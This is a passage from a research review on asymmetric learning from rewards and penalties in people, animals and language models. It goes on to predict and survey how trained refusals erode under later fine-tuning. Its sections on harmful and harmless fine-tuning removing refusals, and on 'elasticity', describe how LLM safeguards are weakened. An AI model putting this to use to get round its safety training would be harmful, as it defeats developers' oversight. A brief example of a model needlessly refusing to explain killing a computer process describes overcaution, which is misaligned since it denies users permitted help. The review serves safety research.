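Unequal learning rates should also affect how people treat risk. Compare a sure payoff of 0.5 with a gamble that pays 1 or 0 with equal chances. A learner whose positive rate is three times its negative rate comes to value the gamble at 0.75 and prefers it, while a learner with the opposite ratio values it at 0.25 and avoids it. In 2012 Niv and colleagues found that people with a higher negative rate learned to avoid risk and those with a higher positive rate learned to seek it, as Homma and Takezawa (2024)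 report in *Risk preference as an outcome of evolutionarily adaptive learning mechanisms*.

However, a preference for safety doesn't prove that the negative rate is higher. Denrell showed in 2007 that a learner with no bias can come to avoid risk if it only sees the outcomes of options it chooses. The learner stops playing the gamble after bad luck, so it never finds out that its estimate is too low. It does correct estimates that are too high, because it keeps playing after good luck and sees more outcomes.

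The evidence from animals is similarly ambiguous. According to Homma and Takezawa, animals typically prefer a fixed amount of food to a gamble between more and less, but prefer a gamble between a short and a long wait to a fixed wait. A single ratio of learning rates would not easily explain both preferences. The preference for variable waits could come from discounting, the tendency to value a reward less the later it arrives. If a reward loses value as $1/(1 + 0.1d)$ after a delay of $d$ seconds, a certain wait of 15 seconds is worth 0.40 and an even chance of no wait or 30 seconds is worth 0.63 on average, so the animal can prefer the gamble even if it learns equally from good and bad surprises.

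Brain research makes separate learning rates plausible but does not show which should be higher. Dopamine neurons typically fire faster after a better-than-expected reward and slower after a worse-than-expected one. These signals may differ in strength because a neuron's firing can rise far above its usual rate but can only fall to zero. Homma and Takezawa describe evidence that the two learning rates depend on different pathways in the striatum, a region deep in the brain. One pathway responds to dopamine through D1 receptors and the other through D2 receptors. Vandendriessche and Palminteri report that partly separate circuits between the cortex and the striatum handle positive and negative prediction errors.

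Reviews of behaviour also disagree about whether positive or negative outcomes have more influence on learning. Homma and Takezawa cite one that finds that humans and some animals give more weight to positive prediction errors, and another that finds faster learning and longer memory after negative experiences. Both can be true, because how far an outcome shifts the next choice is a different quantity from how long the experience is remembered, just as the size of a gradient step differs from how long its effect lasts.

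### When unequal rates help a learner

A biased estimate sounds like a defect, but choosing well only requires ranking the options correctly, and a bias can make the ranking easier. The odds formula gives the long-run gap between two machines for different ratios of the rates:

| Chances of winning | True gap | Gap if $\alpha^+$ is three times $\alpha^-$ | Gap if $\alpha^-$ is three times $\alpha^+$ |
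|---|---|---|---|
| 10% and 40% | 0.30 | 0.42 | 0.15 |
| 60% and 90% | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.42 |

Optimism, or learning more from wins than from losses, widens the gap between the slot machines' estimated values when wins are rare, and pessimism widens it when wins are common. Cazé and van der Meer analysed this effect for two-armed tasks in 2013. Neither bias gives a net benefit to a learner that faces both kinds of environment equally often.

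Risk is another reason for the positive and negative learning rates to differ. Homma and Takezawa simulated 70 populations of learners, each facing one task with a safer and a riskier option. Both rates evolved over 5,000 generations, with the learners that gained the most reward leaving the most offspring. The negative rate evolved to be higher in tasks where the safer option gave more reward, and the positive rate evolved to be higher in all but three of the tasks where the riskier option did.

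Natural selection acted more strongly on the negative rate. It rose to between 0.63 and 0.93 in tasks that favoured the safe option and dropped below 0.25 in most tasks that favoured the risky one, while the positive rate often stayed near its starting value. Denrell's argument may explain this. A learner that reacts strongly to a loss abandons the risky option before finding out how good it is, so it does worse when that option is the better one.

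In further simulations, each learner faced four tasks in its lifetime. When at least one task favoured the riskier option, the positive learning rate evolved to be higher on average. These learners still avoided risk when the safer option was better, because they eventually learned from bad outcomes. The pattern persisted when a tendency to repeat choices could also evolve. The learners are simulated, so their true learning rates are known and the problems of fitting don't arise.

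In Harada's experiment, students who learned more from positive feedback than from negative feedback tended to score lower. Each 0.1 increase in the gap between the two learning rates was associated with a final score about 134 points lower, against an average of roughly 2,400. The decks with large gains had even larger losses, so students who underweighted losses kept drawing from them.

### Language models given the tasks in a prompt

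A language model's parameters stay fixed while it plays one of these games. The prompt lists the earlier choices and their payoffs, the model names its next choice, and the researcher adds the result to the list. The model learns during the game only through this list, so a fitted $\alpha^-$ of 0.1 describes how text about a loss affects the next answer. It isn't the step size of a training algorithm, and it doesn't measure how training on a penalized sample would change the weights.

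Schubert and colleagues gave the task from Lefebvre and colleagues to Claude v1.3, a 2023 model, as a series of casino visits. They ran it 50 times, with 96 visits per run. The fitted learning rates were 0.87 for positive prediction errors and 0.10 for negative ones. People also had a higher rate for positive errors, but the difference was smaller. By the long-run formula, a learner with Claude's rates would value a machine that pays out half the time at 90% of the full prize.

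The model also reproduced the other human findings. When the prompt also listed what the other machine would have paid, the bias reversed for that machine. In another version, half the entries described what "someone else" had played. Claude's learning rates for its own choices were 0.35 and 0.08, while a single rate best described its learning from the other player's choices. The payoffs were of the same kind in both cases, so attributing a choice to someone else was enough to change how the model used the result.

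Schubert and colleagues tested whether the bias is an error by training small transformers from scratch to earn as much as possible in such games, with each machine's chance of winning drawn uniformly from 0 to 1. They froze the weights and fitted the same learning models to the trained agents' choices. The agents earned more than people or Claude and showed all three effects. Schubert and colleagues conclude that asymmetric updating may be a rational strategy rather than a bias.

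The result may reflect the fitting more than the agents' learning. For machines drawn in this way, the statistically best estimate after $n$ plays moves by $1/(n+3)$ of the prediction error at the next play, whether the news is good or bad. Two-rate models fitted to an agent close to this ideal should therefore show no asymmetry in its estimates, but they showed a strong one. The agents may have used good and bad news differently, or the unequal rates may have come from something else, such as a learning rate that declines with experience or a policy of staying with a machine that works. The same problem arose with Harada's students. Schubert and colleagues themselves caution that some other process could produce the pattern.

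### Later models and the habit of repeating

Katahira's objection is stronger for language models, which can repeat an action simply because it is common in the prompt. *LLMs are Greedy Agents* (2025) found that Gemma2 2B, a small model, assigned more probability to whichever action appeared most often in its context, even when that action earned low rewards. The 27-billion-parameter version mostly did not do this, but it settled early on the best action it had tried and explored too little. The learning models that Schubert and colleagues compared differ in their learning rates but have no term for repetition, so some of Claude's asymmetry could come from a tendency to repeat common actions.

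*Rigidity in LLM Bandits with Implications for Human-AI Dyads* (2026) tested models on two options that each gave a reward 25% of the time, so neither was better. The models almost always tried option X first, and a few early rewards were enough to keep them choosing it. In one setting with very random sampling, choices were split evenly on average, but individual runs were often lopsided. The share of X had a standard deviation of 36 percentage points across runs, twice the figure for people.

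Wang, Ward and Zhang (2026) ran the most detailed follow-up in *Comparative reversal learning reveals rigid adaptation in LLMs under non-stationary uncertainty*. Three language models each played 200 games of 250 trials. Each choice won or lost 100 coins, and the better option changed several times per game without warning. All three models repeated a winning choice more than 93% of the time. The table gives the results for unpredictable changes, with the learning rate for positive feedback first in each pair. The simpler fit updates only the value of the chosen option. The other fit updates the values of both options, assuming that the unchosen one would have had the opposite result.

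| | Switches after a loss | Rates, chosen option only | Rates, both options |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 4% | 0.14 and 0.03 | 0.52 and 0.02 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 21% | 0.25 and 0.26 | 0.38 and 0.15 |
| GPT-5.2 | 21% | 0.18 and 0.11 | 0.26 and 0.09 |
| People | 50% | 0.94 and 0.76 | 0.98 and 0.50 |

In both fits, DeepSeek hardly reacted to losses, but the results for Gemini differ. In the simpler fit, Gemini's learning rates for positive and negative feedback are equal, and a very high inverse temperature accounts for its rare switching, 8.5 compared with 1.3 for people. In the fuller fit, its positive rate is 2.5 times its negative one. Both fits use the same choices, so the conclusion about whether Gemini learns asymmetrically depends on which fit the researcher prefers. Wang and colleagues therefore treat the rates as descriptions within a shared model, not as measurements of a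 mechanism, and they warn that a habit of repeating choices could still affect the rates.

Staying after a loss was sometimes reasonable, because when the better option still loses 20% of the time, one loss is weak evidence that anything has changed. Gemini won 136 of 250 trials on average and people won 137, although people switched more than twice as often after losses than Gemini did.

Hayes, Yax and Palminteri (2024), in *Large Language Models are Biased Reinforcement Learners*, found that models value a payoff in a prompt partly by comparing it with nearby payoffs. The same payoff could therefore count as positive in one context and negative in another, much as the baseline in training determines which responses count as successes. *Semantic Bandits* (2026) reports, from a small number of runs, that models explored much more when the payoffs were negative numbers than when they were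 formally equivalent positive ones. Adding a constant to every reward doesn't change the optimum of a training objective, but it apparently does change how a model responds to rewards it reads in a prompt.

A bias that people and models share is weak evidence that they learn in the same way. Horowitz and Plonsky (2025), in *LLM Agents Display Human Biases but Exhibit Distinct Learning Patterns*, found that in repeated choices with feedback, models, like people, gave too little weight to rare events. The reasons differed, because the models reacted much more strongly than people to the latest outcomes.

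### Where bad outcomes have the larger effect

Outside slot-machine games, the direction of the asymmetry varies, but it still matters who made the choice. In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change of Mind* (Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues, 2025), models were less likely to change their earlier answer if they could see it before answering again. This effect disappeared when the prompt attributed the answer to another model, which is also evidence against simple copying as the cause.

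Bad news can have a larger effect than good news when no choice is at stake. *Large language models exhibit unreliable updating of clinical judgment* (2026) gave models new evidence about a patient and recorded how far their estimate of the patient's risk moved. Evidence that the patient was getting worse moved the estimate further than matched evidence of improvement, by 5 percentage points when the evidence was subtle and 20 when it was strong. The difference remained after an adjustment for the fact that an estimate near zero has more room to rise than to fall.

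Bad outcomes also had more influence than good ones when models wrote down what they had learned. Many AI agents keep a file of lessons from earlier runs and read it before the next one. *Lessons from Luck* (Nakayashiki, 2026) tested whether luck affects such lessons. In 256 invented tasks, a log showed that one tool succeeded 80% to 93% of the time and another 50% to 70%. A model read about a run in which one of the tools had succeeded or failed by chance, and wrote a lesson. A fresh session of the same model then read the lesson, the full log and the last result, and picked a tool.

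Across 11 models, the next session picked the worse tool 11.6% of the time when given a lesson from an unlucky failure of the better tool, and 0.4% of the time when given an irrelevant note instead. Lessons from a lucky success of the worse tool had almost no effect (0.2 percentage points). The models differed greatly. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol never picked the worse tool in the first comparison, while Qwen 3.8 Max picked it 39% of the time after reading a lesson from a failure.

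The asymmetry may come more from the instructions than from the models. After a failure, the standard instruction was to consider why the run had failed and how to prevent it, which implies that something needed to change. When Nakayashiki used the same instruction for successes and failures and allowed the writer to recommend no change, the model picked the worse tool in the next session only 3.1% of the time after an unlucky failure. The log also matters, because its evidence counts against a lesson that favours the worse tool but is less conclusive after the better tool fails. In tasks where the log included a statement that failures were independent accidents, failure lessons had less than a quarter of the effect they had in other tasks.

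## What the learning-rate models predict for trained safety behaviour

Psychologists developed the two-rate model to describe how people and animals choose between a few options. Its application to language-model training is inferred from similar formulas, and the experiments behind the two-rate model don't test whether it applies there. But it makes predictions about behaviour that training first penalizes and later rewards or ignores, and experiments on language models could disprove each one.

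### Value, prediction error and learning rate in training

In the two-rate model, an option's value determines how likely the learner is to choose it. The nearest counterpart in a language model is the logit of a behaviour or, with two behaviours, the log-odds of one against the other. They match most closely in RLHF with a penalty for drifting from the reference model. Under the optimal policy, the log-odds of compliance against refusal equal their reference value plus the reward difference divided by $\beta$, so the rewards act like values and $1/\beta$ acts like the inverse temperature. Without the penalty, if refusal earns even slightly more than compliance, ideal training raises its log-odds indefinitely, so a logit represents a preference rather than an estimate of a payoff.

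The advantage corresponds to the prediction error, since both subtract a comparison level from an outcome. PPO usually trains a second network to predict the expected reward, and that prediction closely resembles $V$. GRPO instead uses the average reward of the current group, so it carries no expectation over from one batch to the next.

The learning rates $\alpha^+$ and $\alpha^-$ correspond to the weights on rewarded and penalized samples, multiplied by the optimizer's step size.

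| Two-rate model | Nearest counterpart in training | Where the match fails |
|---|---|---|
| Value of an option | Logit of a behaviour | A logit has no limits and need not settle at a payoff |
| Prediction error | Advantage | The comparison level may come from the current group alone |
| $\alpha^+$ and $\alpha^-$ | Weights on rewarded and penalized samples | Gradient length, clipping and Adam also change the effect |
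| An untried option keeps its value | None | Responses share parameters, so training on one changes others |

DPO does not compare a reward with an expectation, but its shared weight acts as a kind of error because it is largest for pairs the model ranks wrongly. The people studied by Palminteri and colleagues showed the reverse pattern, with a higher learning rate for feedback that confirmed their choice.

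The contrast is real, but it partly compares different quantities. Any learner that corrects errors changes more after a surprise. In people, the higher rate for confirming feedback multiplies an error that is often small, because they expected the choice to turn out well. DPO scales its updates by the error but has no extra multiplier for confirmation. Palminteri and colleagues also found that people with a stronger bias settled more firmly on one of two equally good options. DPO's weighting counteracts this, so there is no reason to assume rates fitted to people describe a model trained with DPO.

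### An unsafe act that sometimes earns approval

Raters and reward models make mistakes, so training sometimes rewards an unsafe response. Suppose an unsafe act pays +1 with probability $p = 0.3$ and −1 otherwise, while refusing always pays 0. As with the slot machines, the value of the act stops drifting when the average rise equals the average fall:

$$\alpha^+ p\,(1 - V) = \alpha^-(1-p)\,(1 + V) , \qquad V^* = \frac{\alpha^+ p - \alpha^-(1-p)}{\alpha^+ p + \alpha^-(1-p)} .$$

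| Learning rates | Long-run value of the unsafe act | Approval rate needed for a positive value |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | −0.4 | Above 50% |
| $\alpha^+$ three times $\alpha^-$ | +0.125 | Above 25% |
| $\alpha^-$ three times $\alpha^+$ | −0.75 | Above 75% |

The last column follows from the numerator, which is positive when

$$p > \frac{\alpha^-}{\alpha^+ + \alpha^-} .$$

A learner with equal rates correctly estimates the unsafe act's average payoff and prefers to refuse. A learner that responds three times as strongly to rewards comes to prefer the unsafe act, even though the act loses 0.4 on average. The result extends beyond two payoffs. *Disappointment Aversion and Expectiles* (2025) proves that learning with unequal rates converges to an expectile, a kind of average that weights outcomes above it differently from outcomes below it. The ratio of the rates can also change. The same paper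 cites a 2004 study in which people with Parkinson's disease learned more from bad outcomes when off medication and more from good outcomes when on it.

This prediction is consistent with the earlier analysis of reinforcement learning, where multiplying every penalty changed the length of the average update but not its direction, because that analysis assumed only two levels of reward. With two levels, the two-rate model also keeps the ranking correct. For example, if refusing also earned a reward of +1 or −1, with equal chances, a learner with $\alpha^+$ three times $\alpha^-$ would value refusing at 0.5 and the unsafe act at 0.125. Unequal rates can reverse the ranking only when there is a third level of reward, such as a certain 0.

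With a certain 0 for refusing, the same threshold appears in the policy gradient. Let $u$ be the probability of the unsafe act. The average reward, used as the baseline, is $-0.4u$, which gives each refusal a small positive advantage of $0.4u$. If training triples every positive advantage, the average push on the log-odds of the unsafe act is proportional to

$$3(0.3)(1 + 0.4u) \;-\; 0.7(1 - 0.4u) \;-\; 3(0.4u) \;=\; 0.2 - 0.56u .$$

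Training pushes the model towards the unsafe act while that act is rare, and the push reaches zero at $u = 0.36$. The model would settle at complying 36% of the time, whereas equal weights would always push it towards refusing. This calculation assumes plain gradient descent, plenty of fresh samples and no penalty for drift, so it shows only that the prediction can carry over to language models.

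A researcher could test this prediction by approving unsafe responses at random, at rates from 10% to 90%, while giving every refusal the same intermediate reward. The prediction holds if the approval rate at which the model starts to comply moves from 50% towards 25% when rewards have triple weight, and towards 75% when penalties do. It fails if this threshold stays at 50% whatever the weights. A threshold away from 50% under equal weights would be even more informative, because the weights could not explain it.

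### After the penalties stop

Suppose penalties have lowered the value of the unsafe act to −0.8, and then every instance of it earns +1. This roughly describes a customer who fine-tunes a model on compliant answers to harmful requests. Every prediction error is now positive, so $\alpha^-$ has no further effect. Each trial removes a fraction $\alpha^+$ of the remaining distance to 1, and after $n$ trials the value is

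$$V_n = 1 - 1.8\,(1-\alpha^+)^n .$$

With $\alpha^+$ at 0.3, the value rises from −0.8 to −0.26 and then to 0.12, passing zero on the second trial. With $\alpha^+$ at 0.1, it is still −0.06 after five trials and passes zero on the sixth. How fast the suppressed act recovers therefore depends on how strongly the learner responds to the new rewards, not on its earlier response to penalties.

Which learning rate matters more depends on the direction of the change in payoffs, which is why simulations in *Learning environment-specific learning rates* appear to show the opposite. In those simulations, a high negative rate helped the learner more than a high positive one when payoffs changed. A learner that has been choosing the better option mostly gets worse results than it expects after such a change, and must first learn to abandon that option. Here the learner starts by avoiding an act that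 has become rewarding, so its results are only ever better than expected, and the positive rate matters more.

Heavier penalties beforehand would hardly help. The value can't fall below −1, and even from there the learner needs only two trials at a learning rate of 0.3, or seven at 0.1, to raise it above zero. A language model may behave differently because log-odds have no lower limit. Suppose its only parameter is the log-odds of complying, and each compliant example raises them by 0.5 times the probability of refusing. The log-odds pass zero after 10 examples if they start at −4 and after 16 if they start at −7, although the starting refusal rates are almost the same, as in the earlier example of two refusing models.

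The two-rate model also keeps no record of past outcomes except $V$. Two learners with the same value and the same rates recover at the same speed, regardless of their past outcomes. By analogy, the most relevant prediction for developers is that rewarding refusals and penalizing compliance should produce equally durable behaviour if they leave a language model with the same log-odds of refusing the prompts in question.

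To test whether the two-rate account is enough, an experiment could train one model to refuse using rewards and another using penalties, then fine-tune both on the same compliant answers. The models would need to have the same log-odds of refusing before fine-tuning, because matching their refusal rates alone would not settle the question. If both lose their refusals at the same speed, and a larger weight on the new examples speeds up both equally, the two-rate account is enough. If the model trained with penalties keeps its refusals longer, or loses them sooner, the sign of the earlier feedback left a difference that the log-odds don't capture.

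### An act that is no longer tried

The recovery in two or six trials assumes that something makes the learner perform the act. A learner that chooses for itself, and values the act at −0.8 and refusing at 0, will seldom try the act, so it will seldom discover that the penalties have stopped. Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, called this the hot stove effect. The name comes from Mark Twain's story, recounted in *A Carnegie perspective on intermittent risk taking in entrepreneurship*, of a cat that sat on a hot stove lid once and never sat on one again, not even a cold one. As mentioned earlier, the same effect can lead an unbiased learner to avoid risk, because the learner corrects only its overestimates.

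A learner can give up on a good option even when its learning rates are equal, but the rates affect how easily this happens. Suppose an act gives a reward of +1 with probability 0.6 and −1 otherwise, and the learner starts with a value of 0 and continues only while the value is not negative. The act is worth 0.2 on average, yet 40% of learners lose on the first try and never return. If a learner with $\alpha^+ = 0.3$ wins first, its value rises to 0.3. A loss on the second try then lowers the value to 0.17 if $\alpha^-$ is 0.1, so the learner continues, but to −0.09 if $\alpha^-$ is 0.3, so it stops.

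A learner can come to underestimate an option without avoiding it completely. *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* (Denrell, 2024) analyses learners who only sample a disappointing option less often. In its example, payoffs have a true average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A learner observes two payoffs, then ten more if the first two average above zero and only one more if they don't. Ten extra payoffs shrink a first average of +1 to about 0.17, while one extra payoff shrinks a first average of −1 only to −0.67. Over all learners, the final average is −0.14 and 59% end below zero, although each learner simply averages the payoffs it has seen.

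The bias fades as samples accumulate, but faster for some learners than for others. *Conformist social learning leads to self-organised prevention against adverse bias* finds it in simulated learners that react strongly to recent outcomes or nearly always choose the option with the higher estimate. In simulations by Homma and Takezawa, learners evolved to choose more randomly in tasks where a risky option was better and most payoffs were positive, because greedier learners kept choosing the safe option. Denrell and March point out, however, that slower or less precise learning makes learners less likely to reject good options early but also slower to abandon bad ones.

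Studies of people suggest that missing information is only part of the explanation. In *Patterns of choice adaptation in dynamic risky environments*, participants adapted more slowly when an option improved than when it got worse. When they saw only the outcome of their own choice, they picked the better option 44% of the time after an improvement and 67% after a decline. Showing them both outcomes narrowed the gap, to 52% and 64%. *The road not taken* tested whether mistaken first impressions persist because people choose selectively, and found only weak support, since participants' lopsided choices evened out over time.

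A language model trained on-policy also learns only from responses that it produces. Suppose developers switch the rewards, so that complying with some request now earns 1 and refusing earns 0. If the model complies with probability $p$, the average push on its log-odds is $p(1-p)$ per sampled response. Supplied examples of compliance push by $1-p$ each, which is $1/p$ times as much. They therefore work twice as fast if the model complies half the time, and 10,000 times as fast if it complies once in 10,000 attempts. In the second case, on-policy training would produce its first compliant response only after about 1,250 groups of eight.

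This persistence is useful when the act is harmful, but the same mechanism would also preserve unwanted refusals, such as a model declining to explain how to kill a computer process, because on-policy training rarely produces the helpful answer that would earn a reward. How long a refusal lasts would also depend on the method of later training. A model could keep refusing throughout a long run of reinforcement learning, then stop after training on a few dozen supplied examples of helpful answers.

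The analogy is weakest where it treats behaviours as separate, because training on code or mathematics can also change a language model's refusals.

One test is to continue training two copies of a refusing model after the penalties end. The first copy trains on its own responses, with compliance rewarded, and the second trains on supplied compliant answers. If the hot stove account is right, the first copy should keep refusing until it happens to comply, which should occur sooner at a higher sampling temperature, and the second should stop refusing at once. If the first copy stops refusing without having sampled any compliant responses, shared parameters matter more than missing experience.

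### Suppressed behaviour that returns

In the first three predictions, a penalty lowers the value of an act and nothing of the old value remains. Research on animals suggests that the old learning often survives. In extinction, a researcher first pairs a tone with a shock, or a lever press with food, and then presents the tone or allows the press without the outcome. The fear or the pressing declines. Bouton (2002), in *Context, Ambiguity, and Unlearning*, reviews four ways in which it comes back:

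| Effect | What brings the behaviour back |
|---|---|
| Spontaneous recovery | Time passes after extinction |
| Renewal | The animal leaves the place where extinction happened |
| Reinstatement | The animal meets the shock or food again on its own |
| Rapid reacquisition | The researcher pairs the tone or action with the outcome again |

Long extinction doesn't prevent renewal. In one experiment Bouton describes, rats had eight pairings of a cue with shock and then 84 presentations of the cue alone in a different chamber. They stopped showing fear after about 20 presentations, but the fear returned when they went back to the first chamber. Other studies found renewal after more than 160 presentations, and at least as much after 100 as after 20. In another experiment, rats spent 10 sessions learning to press a lever for a mixture of heroin and cocaine, then had 20 sessions without the drug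 in a different chamber. Back in the original chamber, still without the drug, they pressed about as often as they had at the start of extinction.

Reinstatement also depends on place, since fear of the tone returned only when the reminder shocks had been given in the test chamber. Reacquisition is less consistent. Rabbits relearned an eye-blink response faster than they had first learned it, but after many extinction trials, relearning a fear can be slower than learning it the first time.

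Extinction withholds a reward or a shock, whereas safety training also penalizes the act itself, which is closer to punishment. *A comparison of renewal, spontaneous recovery, and reacquisition after punishment and extinction* (Broomer and Bouton, 2022) tested both procedures in rats that had learned to press a lever for food. For some rats the food then stopped, while for others it continued but pressing occasionally also brought a shock. Pressing returned to a similar degree in both groups after a change of chamber, and again after a week's wait. When food became available without shocks, however, the extinguished rats resumed pressing rapidly and the punished rats did not. Broomer and Bouton attribute this difference to the punished rats having learned to hold back while food was available, which made the return of food a smaller change for them.

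Punishment and extinction also seem to involve partly different brain mechanisms. Marchant, Campbell and colleagues (2018), in *Context-induced relapse after extinction versus punishment*, report that temporarily silencing the basolateral amygdala reduced relapse to cocaine seeking after extinction but increased it after punishment.

Withholding a reward and imposing a penalty may be equivalent in reinforcement learning with a baseline, because adding a constant to every reward leaves the advantages unchanged.

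### Why the old learning might survive

A single value can't explain these effects, because a value that has fallen to zero contains no trace of its earlier level. *The computational nature of memory modification* describes this as the main weakness of the Rescorla-Wagner model and many like it, which treat extinction as unlearning. Alternatively, a large, persistent prediction error may lead the animal to infer that the situation has changed and store a new memory beside the old one. If so, reducing the shocks gradually should keep the errors small enough that the animal updates the original memory instead of storing a new one.

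Gershman, Jones and colleagues (2013), in *Gradual extinction prevents the return of fear*, tested this on rats that had learned to fear a tone. All the rats then heard 24 tones. One group received no more shocks. A second received five, at growing intervals, and a third received five at shrinking intervals. The last nine tones were free of shocks for everyone. The table gives the percentage of the tone that the rats spent frozen in two experiments, one with a 30-day wait and one with two reminder shocks:

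| Group | End of extinction → 30 days later | End of extinction → after reminder shocks |
|---|---|---|
| No shocks | 24 → 28 | 13 → 54 |
| Shocks become rarer | 30 → 22 | 26 → 32 |
| Shocks become more frequent | 27 → 34 | 23 → 56 |

The second and third groups had the same number of shocks, so the order made the difference. The effect was small after 30 days and large after the reminder, although part of the larger effect was fear of the chamber itself. The gradual method looked worse at first, since those rats froze more than the standard group on the day after extinction. In *Corrigendum*, Gershman, Jones and colleagues (2021) removed one rat that they had included by mistake, and the main result did not change.

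Kennedy, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Prediction error determines how memories are organized in the brain*, weakened the shocks step by step instead of making them rarer. Two weeks later, these rats showed less fear than rats whose shocks had stopped abruptly. In a second experiment that difference was not significant, but the gradual group again showed less fear after a reminder shock. The same weak shocks in a scrambled order did not produce this benefit.

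*Explaining the Return of Fear with Revised Rescorla-Wagner Models* (Paskewitz, Stoddard and Jones, 2022) shows that a Rescorla-Wagner model can reproduce the return of fear without assuming separate memories, if it also learns about the surroundings. Suppose the tone has a weight of 1 after conditioning and a new chamber starts at 0. Extinction in that chamber lowers both weights equally until they add up to zero, which leaves the tone at 0.5 and the chamber at −0.5. The chamber has become a safety signal, so half the fear returns when the tone is played elsewhere. If negative weights also decay with time, the model produces spontaneous recovery.

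This version applies more easily to language models, because gradient descent also divides a change among all the features that are present. In a toy case, the log-odds of complying with a harmful request are the sum of a weight for the request, at +4, and a weight for the chat format used in safety training, at 0. If training lowers the total to −4 by changing both weights equally, the request's weight ends at 0 and the format's at −4. The model then complies 2% of the time in that format and 50% of the time in another format. Rewarding refusals and penalizing compliance would divide the change in the same way, so neither would protect better than the other when the format is different.

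The other effects translate less well. A model's parameters don't change between uses, so nothing corresponds to the passage of time, although unrelated training might have a similar effect. A few harmful examples on one topic could act as a reminder, reviving compliance on others. Gradient descent has no explicit step that starts a new memory after a large error, so there is little reason to expect gradual safety training to help the way gradual training helped rats.

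Two observations would support the idea that training suppresses an unsafe behaviour without removing it. First, the model would again comply with unsafe requests when they came in formats that had not affected compliance before safety training. Second, a model that once had the behaviour would relearn it faster than one that never did, even if both started with the same log-odds. If refusals held in unfamiliar formats and both models learned at the same speed, a single value would describe the behaviour well enough.

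## Experiments on how long trained safety behaviour lasts

To test how long safety behaviour lasts, researchers take a model that refuses harmful requests, train it on something else and then count refusals again. They have varied the later training, the amount of safety data and when the model sees that data. They have rarely varied whether the feedback is positive or negative, so most of the evidence is only indirectly relevant to how the two differ.

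### Refusals after harmless fine-tuning

Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Routing Breaks*, started with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. They kept one version of each as released and gave two others extra safety training, on 256 or about 10,000 examples. They then trained every version on Alpaca, a public set of ordinary instructions and answers. A judge model measured the share of unsafe answers to HEx-PHI, a benchmark of harmful requests:

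| Model | Extra safety examples | Before | After 100 harmless examples | After 5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | None | 6.2% | 75.4% | 71.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 256 | 0% | 85.7% | 74.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 10,000 | 0% | 59.6% | 67.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | None | 7.3% | 63.6% | 57.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 256 | 0% | 72.4% | 69.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 10,000 | 0% | 67.5% | 57.6% |

After 100 harmless examples, every version gave unsafe answers to most of the requests. Other abilities suffered less, but the released version of Llama still fell from 68.6 to 55.0 on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge. Guessing scores 25, so the model lost nearly a third of its lead over guessing. Qwen's score fell only from 74.3 to 69.7, so its results are better evidence that refusals are unusually fragile.

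The method used for later training also matters. LoRA trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the original ones fixed. With LoRA, the released Llama gave unsafe answers 2.4% of the time after 100 examples, but 44.8% of the time after 5,000.

In *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned eight chat models with 8 to 32 billion parameters on five harmless datasets, mostly with LoRA, producing 138 fine-tuned models. Compliance with harmful requests rose by at least 10 percentage points in 84 of them. In the LoRA runs that crossed this threshold, compliance rose from 0.7% to between 34% and 59% for Llama-3.1-8B, and from 2.1% to between 13% and 22% for Qwen3-32B. Three datasets of general or coding instructions caused nearly all the increases. Training on school mathematics or medical exam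 questions barely changed refusals, except that mathematics weakened them in OLMo-2-13B.

Harmless training therefore doesn't always erode refusals. Compliance rates also varied between runs that differed only in their random seed, by a median of 5 points and by as much as 26, so a single run per method would be a poor test of durability.

### Elasticity

Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Resist Alignment*, found that models given more safety training lost its effects faster when they were later trained toward the opposite behaviour. They call the tendency to return to pretrained behaviour "elasticity".

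Their theory treats training as data compression, since a model that predicts a dataset well can also encode it in few bits. Suppose a model has learned several datasets and a small amount of new data disturbs it. Under the theory's assumptions, the loss of compression on dataset $i$ is inversely proportional to the size of that dataset:

$$\Delta\gamma_i \propto \frac{1}{|D_i|} .$$

If the pretraining data is 10,000 times as large as the safety data, the disturbance harms compression of the safety data 10,000 times as much as compression of the pretraining data. Ji and colleagues compare this to two springs joined end to end, where the weaker spring stretches further. The derivation treats the model as having learned all the data at once, so the order of training doesn't affect the result.

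In the main experiment, Ji and colleagues trained Gemma-2B and Llama2-7B on 1,000 to 10,000 safe answers and then on fewer unsafe ones. Models that had seen more safe answers were safer at first, but their safety declined faster and they ended up less safe. The same happened when they trained models to write favourable film reviews and then unfavourable ones. The initial decline was faster in larger models and in models with more pretraining.

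In the paper, "positive data" means the safe answers and favourable reviews, but the model was also trained to imitate the unsafe answers and unfavourable reviews that followed. Training raised the probability of every example in both stages and penalized none, so the result doesn't show that the effects of rewards fade faster than those of penalties. The later data also directly opposed the earlier data, unlike the harmless data in the previous experiments.

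A faster initial decline is expected anyway, because imitating unlikely answers produces larger gradients. But larger gradients can't explain why the models with more safety training ended up less safe. If refusal depended only on its log-odds, as in the earlier one-number model, the language model that started with higher log-odds would gradually lose its lead but never fall behind. If the reversal is real, safety training must also change something else, perhaps how strongly the model responds to later examples in the same format.

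The figures from Guo and colleagues fit this only in part. The versions with 256 extra safety examples started at 0% unsafe answers, yet after 100 harmless examples they were less safe than the released versions. The gap was 4 to 10 points across both models and both harmless datasets. The versions with 10,000 extra examples were safer than those with 256 in all four cases, so more safety data helped in that range, but a small amount may have been worse than none. Each figure is an average of only two runs, so the smaller differences could be chance.

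### From whole datasets to single examples

Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, applied the idea of elasticity to individual training examples. They proposed that an example pulls a model back towards its pretrained state if its answer is far from what the safety-trained model would write. Such an example has a long gradient. They measured the gradient lengths of 15,000 harmless examples and trained models on different selections of 3,000. The table gives the share of successful harmful requests on AdvBench, another safety benchmark:

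| Training examples | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.1% | 3.2% |
| Gradient length near the median | 5.8% | 4.9% |
| Random | 12.7% | 9.8% |
| Longest gradients | 18.4% | 15.1% |

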